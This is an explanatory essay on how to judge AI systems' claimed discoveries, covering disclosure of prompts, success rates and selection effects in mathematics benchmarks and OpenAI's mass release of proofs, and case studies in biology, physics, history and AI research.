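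When AI was essential to a result, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important raw prompts and outputs. They did this for three of their own papers and added a one-page "Human-AI Interaction Card" to each, which lists who asked for what and what came back. Publishing the prompts also lets other people repeat the experiment. The team gave the three eigenweights prompts to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model without Aletheia's harness. It failed on all three, so the prompts alone had not given away the answer.

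Selected excerpts are less reliable, because the person who selects them can leave out a hint. Anthropic has published a fuller, annotated record of one of its agents at work. The notes are clearly separate from the record, and numbered messages let readers check them against it. But Claude wrote the notes afterwards, and short summaries replace most of the agent's commands and their output, so a reader who wants to know what a file contained has to trust the summary.

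A record good enough to settle a dispute like the one over Navier–Stokes would need:

- every prompt in full, with its date and the person or program that wrote it
- every file, web page and earlier result that the system opened
- the exact version of the model and the end date of its training data
- the abandoned approaches, with who or what stopped each one
- successive drafts that show where each main idea first appeared
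- a separate run without the suspected hints, if one is affordable

Digital fingerprints of the files, published with the announcement, would reveal any later changes. An outside auditor could inspect training data and private messages that a company can't release. The company should also publish the record at the same time as the claim. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit complains that OpenAI's claims about Yang–Mills went unchallenged for a month because nobody outside the company could read the material behind them.

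The largest projects leave records too long for anyone to read in full. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and at ten seconds each, reading them would take more than ten months without a break. A judge can instead search for where the central idea first appears and read the messages just before it, which will usually show whether a person suggested it.

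## Counting attempts, failures and costs

Even a complete record of how a system found one proof doesn't show which other problems the system tried and failed to solve. Suppose two companies each announce that their model has solved 10 open problems. One model tried 12 problems and the other tried 4,000. The announcements could look identical, but if the problems were all equally hard, the first model is far more likely to solve another problem of that difficulty.

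Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems attempted, including failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which Terence Tao observed that most evidence on AI and research mathematics has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies report their successes, but seldom how many problems they tried, how many times they tried each one or what the failures cost.

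### How selection changes what a success means

A company can choose problems that suit its model, run the model many times on each, and publish only the results it finds impressive. This can produce a longer list of successes without any improvement in the model, though it needn't be dishonest and doesn't make a correct proof wrong.

Repeated runs can greatly increase a model's chance of solving a problem at least once. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent run has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell this model from one that solves the problem every time.

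Selection does more harm when nobody has checked the proofs in Lean. Suppose a model offers a confident proof for each of 1,000 problems, and 50 of the proofs are correct. If reviewers miss the error in one of every 20 wrong proofs, they will accept about 48 of the 950 wrong ones, so nearly half the proofs that pass review will be wrong. Lean would reject all the wrong proofs, but it can't show how many attempts came before a correct one.

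### One attempt at each of 68 problems

For FrontierMath Erdős, Thomas Bloom went through the 652 Erdős problems then open and chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI then gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help or internet access, but had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Only a proof or disproof in Lean counted.

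A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 2.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With so few successes, the uncertainty is large. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 10% for Astra and 0% to about 5% for a model that solved none. These intervals are only a rough guide, because Bloom didn't choose the problems at random. Also, seven of the problems concern the same kind of number set, so one new idea might be enough to solve several.

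The intervals overlap, so the scores alone don't establish that Astra is better than the others. Repeated attempts are better evidence. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models solved neither problem, and luck is an unlikely explanation for that.

The repeats also show that Astra solves a few of the problems dependably and most of them rarely or never. If its chance of success were 2.9% on every problem, the odds against six successes in six attempts at Problem 74 would be more than a billion to one.

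Astra also disproved Problem 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom left this third solution out of the score because it cost $405, more than the $300 limit for an attempt. The attempt went over the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. Epoch AI metered the run at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's, so attempts that reached the limit had actually cost about $550.

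Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n such numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can fall below any given fraction of 2ⁿ. This was probably the oldest open Erdős problem, but the headline score excludes it because the solution cost $105 too much.

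### Five figures from the same list

Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model solved five of the 68 problems at least once across all attempts, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Each of the following figures answers a different question:

| Figure | Where it comes from | Question it answers |
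|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 (2.9%) | One attempt per problem, up to $300 | How often does a single modest attempt succeed? |
| 5 of 68 (7.4%) | All of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra | How many of the problems can the model solve, at the least? |
| About $10,000 per solution | 68 attempts at up to $300, two solutions | What does a solution cost if every failure stops at $300? |
| More than $44,000 per problem solved | Over $220,000, five problems | What does a solution cost if someone keeps trying? |
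| 17 of 68 (25%) | Solutions by anyone, with any method, by 29 October | How quickly are such problems being solved? |

Persistence helped, but not much. Astra solved Problems 548 and 571 once each in three attempts. Another 56 problems resisted 172 attempts between them.

If Epoch AI had published only the cheapest successful run for each of the five problems, it could truthfully have announced five important solutions for less than $1,600, although the whole effort cost about 140 times as much. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, gives a cost that also excludes failures. The computing needed to find the ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. He read the $2,000 as the cost of each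 solution, but OpenAI's wording makes it the total for all ten.

The 2.9% may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of budget before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. OpenAI's written proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

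### Sealed answers and other fixed sets

First Proof tests models on research questions whose answers only the question-setters know. For the first round, in February 2026, 11 mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own work. They had solved all ten but had not published the solutions, which they kept encrypted until the deadline. When they tested public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, the models confidently offered proofs for all ten. Two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three.

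OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at least six solutions were probably correct. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company lowered this to at least five after experts found a mistake. Staff had sometimes intervened with prompts, so even a final count could not be compared with that of a model working alone. Pachocki acknowledged that the method "leaves a lot to be desired".

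In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and that at least one submission passed on seven of the ten problems. That 70% combines the results of all four systems, so the best single system may have scored less. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval is about 6% to 51% for two successes in ten, and about 40% to 89% for seven. The results measure skill at research problems that specialists have already solved with short proofs, which is easier than solving problems nobody has solved.

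FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of 50 unsolved problems from working mathematicians. Each answer is something a program can check, such as a particular network or polynomial, so no referees are needed. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so a perfect system might score only 60% to 90%. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to obtain the first solution, to a problem in the "moderately interesting" class. Three models later solved the same problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own harness, so the original success was not a fluke of one conversation.

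Two broader sweeps of the Erdős problems had low success rates. Google DeepMind's Aletheia correctly answered 13 of 700 problems, or 1.9%. The rate falls to 0.6% if only the four apparently new answers count. Another team ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and resolved nine, or 2.5%. But some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously solved. These percentages are not a fair way to rank the systems against Astra, because both sweeps included many neglected problems, which Bloom's list deliberately left out.

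### The 722 manuscripts of 6 October

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts is not the number of problems solved.

This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, about 4,000 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the 372 families are the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The model may have solved other problems too minor to include, and some of the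 published proofs may be wrong.

OpenAI has still not published the problems its model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks on the Riemann proof, argues that it should. A list would show whether the model fails in particular fields, and would let outsiders try the next model on the same problems. It might also reveal who chose the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of them, which were very specific or went against expert opinion. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company did not answer Scientific American's question about this. A model that sets its own questions can favour ones it can answer, so a 9% success rate on such questions would be weaker evidence of ability than the same rate on Bloom's list.

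OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If the failures also took three hours each, the whole exercise used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for every published family. The true figure could be higher, since failed attempts often run until they reach a limit. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results.

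Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the standard procedure of one prompt and three hours, a case of the Hodge conjecture and a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. Both are among the most famous results, but they don't show what the standard procedure usually achieves.

### How much of the October release has held up

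One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

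At release, 127 of the results came with Lean code. By 29 November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. If that means 42% of the 372 families, about 156 have passed a computer check. The success rate on the 4,000 problems posed would then be about 4% counting only checked results, or 9% counting them all. Sutherland expects most of the remaining proofs to be correct or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Engadget wrote that an advisory group of mathematicians had "confirmed" the results, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them.

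In October, OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, because it allows no zeros with real part above 1/2. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November, so the October theorem is true whether or not OpenAI's own argument is sound.

Bloom's list is a better check on selection, because he fixed it before the release and had no part in choosing OpenAI's problems. He estimated in August that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the October release accounts for many of the 17 solved since. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's model is good at more than the questions chosen to suit it. But the result isn't comparable to Astra's 2.9% score, because OpenAI did not work under Epoch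 AI's budget and may have tried some problems several times.

### The Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including its claim about Yang–Mills theory, but did not say how many other problems the system had attempted. Asked on a podcast whether OpenAI had more breakthroughs it hadn't published, Sam Altman replied, "We do. Of course", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*. So outsiders don't know how many problems the system has solved or how many it has failed to solve.

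The Kakeya conjecture grew out of a question about how little space a thin needle needs to turn around. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof in any number of dimensions. The company's model proved a stronger statement about waves, the local smoothing conjecture, which implies both the Kakeya conjecture and another well-known one. A mistake in that proof could therefore invalidate all three claims, much as the sign error spread through three manuscripts. OpenAI released the written argument for experts to examine. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* mentions a Lean check only for the computer science result, and no outside specialist appears to have publicly confirmed the Kakeya proof.

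The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Some methods avoid trying every setting, but under ETH the worst-case time must still grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's model produced a claimed refutation, an algorithm whose time would grow more slowly than any exponential. That would still be too slow to settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

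This claim has better support than the one about Kakeya. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI put the proof into Lean with a slightly weaker time limit than the paper's, which is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They have to check that the Lean statement defines an algorithm and counts its steps in the usual way. TechRadar described the result as neither peer reviewed nor independently verified. Until the reviewers report, the result is a probable but unconfirmed success.

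The mathematicians who advise on such releases have asked companies to publish information about how they select tasks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. For the October 26 results, that would mean publishing at least the list of problems attempted and the number of runs on each.

### What a single hard success proves

Failure rates arguably don't matter once a system has done something hard enough. If a system proves a theorem that generations of mathematicians could not, it can do mathematics of that kind, however often it fails elsewhere. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof". Luck is a poor explanation for them, because guesswork does not produce a long, valid argument.

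People judge mathematicians in the same way, without asking how many problems a Fields medallist failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released its result about the zeta function, Alex Kontorovich wrote that it would have immediately earned a human a Fields Medal. If AI had to solve most of the problems it tries, the same standard would disqualify every mathematician who has worked on hard ones.

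The reply is right about whether the ability exists, provided that the problem was hard, the proof is correct and the system did the essential work. But comparing Astra's 2.9% with a human score of zero on the same list would be a mistake, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. His database also holds hundreds of solved problems, many of which people solved long before language models existed.

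One success also can't show how common such successes are, what they cost or what sort of ideas they need. Epoch AI wrote in July that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques instead of developing new theory. Solving a problem it was given doesn't show that a system can find a good one itself. Litt says that in his own research, finding the right intermediate statement is often much harder than proving it.

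The success rate matters most to someone deciding whether to use the system. If a mathematician with $3,000 gave Astra one attempt at each of ten problems picked at random from Bloom's list as it stood in August, her chance of getting at least one solution would be about 26%, or between 8% and 65% if the true rate lies within the 95% interval. The fact that Astra once disproved Erdős's first serious conjecture shows that her money might not be wasted, but she couldn't work out those odds from it. OpenAI's unreleased model would probably improve her odds, but no one can measure by how much until someone outside the company can run it on a fixed list with a fixed budget.

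## Judging discoveries outside mathematics

Lean can confirm a proof within hours, but there is no such program for establishing what an enzyme does, how gravity works inside a black hole or who drew the pictures in an old sketchbook. Researchers in these fields depend on slower checks. They predict a result before anyone measures it, have other laboratories repeat the work, compare the claim with what specialists already knew or suspected, and give critics time to find mistakes.

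Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) uses general relativity to show why it matters whether a prediction comes before the measurement. Einstein's theory accounted for a shift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds a century, which astronomers had known about for decades but could not explain. It also implied that the Sun should bend passing starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives, which astronomers tested during the eclipse of 1919. The starlight result was more convincing because nobody can adjust a theory, even unconsciously, to fit a measurement not yet made. Mercury's orbit was still good evidence, since Einstein had not adjusted his theory to fit it.

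A second laboratory helps most if its evidence is independent. Two teams that analyse the same measurements can catch each other's errors in analysis, but a fault in the measurements will mislead both.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Biologists already use such enzymes to copy genetic material and edit genomes.

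A conventional search of a genetic database finds relatives of known genes and sorts them by features that researchers chose in advance, so it misses oddities in other features. An expert can spot these oddities by eye, but can't look through billions of proteins. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tried using Claude to look for them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases and picked out 20 for a closer look.

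One agent examined the DNA around one of these genes and noticed a unit of about 200 letters that repeated at regular intervals, with a gene for an unknown protein nearby. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The team named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the partner gene as parts of a system.

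People chose the type of enzyme to search for and did all the laboratory work. They first went back to data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had recorded the RNA that a virus called SA1 produced while infecting bacteria. They then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and measured the RNA there, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains. The evidence for each part of the claim differs:

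| Claim | Evidence at the time of the announcement |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie beside the two genes | The DNA sequences themselves |
| The repeats produce small RNA molecules | The 2022 infection data and Anthropic's *E. coli* experiment |
| The enzyme copies these RNA molecules into DNA | None |
| The system works like CRISPR or could edit genes | A resemblance, and early experiments that Anthropic considers suggestive |

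Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Only the first two claims have direct support. To establish the third, a laboratory could purify the enzyme, give it RNA from the repeats and check whether it makes the matching DNA.

The result also fits what the field was already looking for. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". His laboratory had found TIGR-Tas, another family of systems with regularly spaced repeats, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria. Zhang's team worked out that those repeats encode an RNA guide, according to the McGovern Institute. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for ART. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

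### The Copenhagen group's four years of work

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. He said the group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

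In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first noticed the enzymes in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 infection data to identify the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

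The two accounts of who came first don't conflict, because Anthropic is talking about published work and Mestre about unpublished work. If dated drafts confirm Mestre's account, a person had already found ART, although it was new to the literature. That would make it a poor example of AI finding something no human had, even if Claude had no help from Mestre.

It is harder to establish whether Claude had help. Yoon and colleagues have session transcripts in which Claude comes across the repeats while reading the DNA, and they found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Both fit an unaided discovery. But a model that had learned from Mestre's drafts might also be more inclined to examine this enzyme or treat the repeats as important, and a transcript would not show whether the drafts were the reason. An outside auditor could search the training data for the drafts. Mestre could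 also ask the model, in a fresh session, about details that appear only in the drafts.

Mestre's account makes the finding more likely to be real, since two groups noticed the same thing, but the support is weaker because both relied on the 2022 infection data. The *E. coli* experiment is separate evidence, but Anthropic ran it, so a test by a third laboratory would add more than another analysis of the 2022 data.

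### Predictions that outside laboratories tested

Protein design allows a cleaner test, because a laboratory can check in a few weeks whether each design works. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview to design binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) for 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports working binders for 14 of the 15 targets. For at least four targets, some binders attached at least as tightly as the best one previously reported.

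The figure of 14 out of 15 counts targets with at least one working design, so it depends on how many designs the laboratories tried for each target. If each design had a 3.7% chance of working, 30 designs would give a 68% chance of at least one success. The success rate per design is more informative. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of Mythos Preview's designs for a target called RBX1 worked, compared with 3.7% of those from human entrants in an earlier Adaptyv Bio competition. Anthropic supplied this comparison, and the human entrants may have had weaker tools.

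Claude also deserves only part of the credit. Adaptyv Bio describes a general model planning the work, specialised programs predicting structures and designing proteins, and an automated laboratory measuring the results. Still, this is stronger evidence than the enzyme case, because the designs came before the measurements, which outsiders made. It shows that Claude can produce proteins that bind, an early step towards a medicine.

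Robin, a research system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also uses laboratory results to decide what to try next. According to Clinical Laboratory International, two of its agents search the literature, and another, Finch, interprets experimental data and proposes follow-up experiments. For macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, Robin proposed an existing glaucoma drug called ripasudil, which had the predicted effect on retinal cells in the laboratory. The work passed peer review and was published in *Nature* in May 2026, but an effect on cells doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

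### AlphaFold

A system doesn't have to be general to do what no human could. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose function depends heavily on the shape it folds into. Biologists could measure these shapes in the laboratory, often over months or years, but for half a century nobody could reliably calculate them from the sequence of amino acids alone. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 did so for most of the proteins in a contest called CASP, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement.

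CASP's organisers ask entrants to predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published, so a successful entry is a real prediction. The organisers can also compare every entrant on the same proteins. Fortune (2026) credits AlphaFold with solving the protein-folding problem, at least in the sense of predicting a protein's final shape, which is a separate question from how the chain reaches that shape.

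AlphaFold has also passed the test of time, because other scientists have made discoveries with it. Biologists usually look for new CRISPR enzymes by searching for sequences similar to known ones. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory compared protein shapes instead and found previously unknown Cas13 enzymes. The Innovative Genomics Institute says AlphaFold2's structures, together with older programs, helped the laboratory find them. These discoveries don't make AlphaFold an AGI, since it can't hold a conversation or plan an errand.

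### A physics result that calculation can check

Some results in theoretical physics are close to mathematics. In October 2026 Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist on a one-year visit to OpenAI, posted a paper on simulating the weak nuclear force. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid of points so that their equations have a precise meaning and a computer can handle them. This works well for the strong force. The weak force is harder because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, and physicists have been trying to build a consistent grid version for about fifty years.

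Martin Lüscher worked out a simpler case in 1998. Craig proposed a way to extend Lüscher's method and refined it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. Astra then led the proof, which covers the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles and every force except gravity. Peter Woit has dismissed much of OpenAI's other work in physics, but he quotes Craig's account in *AI and Chiral Fermions* and considers the result more interesting for fundamental physics than OpenAI's mass release of mathematics.

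Craig and his colleagues proposed tests of the method, including checks in Lean, and Astra carried them out. A Lean check is reliable whoever runs it, but Astra's other tests could share a mistake with its proof, so outsiders need to repeat them. Woit had not followed the details himself. If the proof is right, Craig and Astra have solved a problem about the equations, and confirming that requires no experiment. The result is credible but unconfirmed.

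### The quantum gravity proposal

A theory of quantum gravity must ultimately match what we observe in nature. Sam Altman has suggested such a theory as a test of AGI. In September 2025, he asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future GPT model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did it would be an AGI. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

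On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted a paper on the subject. He credits months of "back and forth collaboration" with GPT-6 Astra for several of its calculations and proofs. The work used about 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

The usual approach to quantum gravity starts with a fixed space-time and treats gravity as small ripples in it, whose quantum units are gravitons. More precise calculations then produce infinities that physicists can't remove. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, instead considers the region between light spreading out from one event and light converging on a later one. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the region's boundary, then applies quantum rules to the quantities that remain free. He reports several checks:

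- The calculation for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons gives a finite answer, while the usual expansion gives an infinite one.
- The theory reproduces the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, in which a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area in the smallest natural units.
- A small correction to that formula matches one that the physicist Ashoke Sen had calculated by a different method.
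- Einstein's equations reappear at low energy, with the first quantum correction.

Failing these checks would count strongly against a theory, but passing them is limited evidence for it. Chandrasekaran knew the entropy formula and Sen's correction in advance, and both come from other theories, not from measurements of a black hole. The paper therefore resembles Einstein's work on Mercury more than the eclipse prediction, though its evidence is weaker than Einstein's because astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit.

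Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* identifies several gaps in the paper, which describes only empty space, offers nothing anyone can currently measure, and relies on a step that one of its footnotes calls heuristic, meaning plausible but not proved. iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a technical critique of the paper. The critic says Chandrasekaran takes as an axiom that his theory respects the central symmetry of general relativity, under which physical laws don't depend on the choice of coordinates, but doesn't prove that a consistent theory meeting all his conditions exists.

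Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that other physicists were mostly sceptical. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London thinks the paper solves none of the serious problems, though he has a rival theory. Hontas Farmer found no testable hypotheses in it. Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the volume of work, which he thinks would have taken years before AI.

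The paper is an unreviewed proposal. It doesn't meet Altman's test, because nobody has shown that it solves quantum gravity and a physicist directed the work. In October, Chandrasekaran described how he used AI on a different problem. He said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and decides which answers matter, and that "you really need human judgement" to tell whether a result is legitimate or relevant. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) gives these remarks in Portuguese.

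### An unsigned sketchbook from 1808

Historians can test a claim about the past against documents that played no part in producing it. The historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an unsigned sketchbook held in a library at Yale University. The drawings follow a journey from Montreal to Fort William in 1808. Many people travelled that way, so the route alone couldn't identify the artist.

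The model named a French aristocrat, Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, and used a 2014 doctoral dissertation to locate a travel journal of his. Humphries then compared the handwriting and the descriptions of the journey, and both matched, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026). The comparison works much like testing a prediction, because a wrong name would probably have led to a journal in different handwriting.

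Claude Fable 5.2 named the same man without finding the journal. Its agreement is weaker evidence than the handwriting, because the two models probably drew on many of the same sources and could make the same mistake. A better check would be for a handwriting expert to compare the sketchbook with several travellers' journals without knowing which one the model had picked. For now, the attribution is well supported but depends on one historian's judgement.

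### Two research questions, two rejections

Experiments in AI research are fast, but no program can decide whether a research idea is worth publishing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to mark the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the people marking its work had spent months on the same question.

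The team did this with two papers in the summer of 2026, using Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs too much from what a model has learned to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and internet access.

The agents read the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. They did all the engineering except for fixing a bug in the harness, which people had to do. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

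The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to build the detector, failed, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agents could consult rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

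Two cases can't establish a failure rate. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both 25% of the time. Two cases can show that agents can do the engineering, since one success is enough for that. The detailed logs also show how these projects went wrong. The same faults appeared in earlier trial runs and when the team repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, so they probably aren't due to a single model or harness alone.

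Several things weaken the verdicts somewhat. The markers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, a bias they disclosed. The agents also had far less time than the original authors, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the main objections concerned the choice of experiments and the reasoning, not the amount of work. A more serious limitation is that the strongest models of November 2026 are newer than those in the study.

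### Is discovery fastest where checking is cheap?

So far, confirmed AI discoveries have come fastest in mathematics, where Lean can reject a wrong proof with little effort. Binder designs take weeks to test, and when Anthropic announced ART, its function was still unknown. Nobody has proposed a practical experiment to test Chandrasekaran's theory.

Cheap checking could cause this pattern in two ways. Developers can train a model on millions of its own attempts if a program marks them, and users can make many attempts and keep only the ones that pass. Suppose a system is right once in 100 attempts. With Lean, someone can run 1,000 attempts and keep about ten correct proofs. If each check is instead a $100 laboratory test, finding ten correct answers costs about $100,000 in tests alone.

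The pattern could also be partly an illusion. A system might already have proposed the correct function for an enzyme, but nobody will count it as a discovery until a laboratory confirms it. Mathematics also needs no equipment or new measurements, and AI companies have put great effort into it.

Comparisons within one field avoid some of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues list several AI research tasks with automatic scoring, such as speeding up the training of a small model, on which agents have beaten human experts. In their own study, agents failed at open-ended questions in the same field. This contrast supports the idea that checking matters, but open-ended questions also require an agent to decide what to investigate, which may also make them harder. The agents in that study also had easy access to criticism from an AI reviewer but made poor use of it.

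AlphaFold shows that an AI system can be checked against measurements that were expensive to make. Laboratories had spent decades measuring protein structures, and Google DeepMind could then use the results, almost for free, to train and test its system. AI may make similar progress in other fields with large stores of reliable measurements, even if each new experiment is slow.

The evidence favours cheap checking as a major cause, though not the only one. Better evidence could come from three kinds of study:

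- **Dated predictions.** Companies could publish all their systems' hypotheses in several sciences before anyone tests them, and outsiders could follow them for years. If the hypotheses that take years to test prove right as often as the quick ones, AI is discovering things equally well in both and only the confirmation is slow.
- **Matched questions.** Researchers could repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models and dozens of questions, choosing pairs that took human specialists about the same time. One question in each pair would have an automatic check and the other would need expert judgement.
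- **New checking methods.** When an automated laboratory makes a slow test quick, AI's success rate on that type of question should rise faster than on similar questions that remain slow to test.

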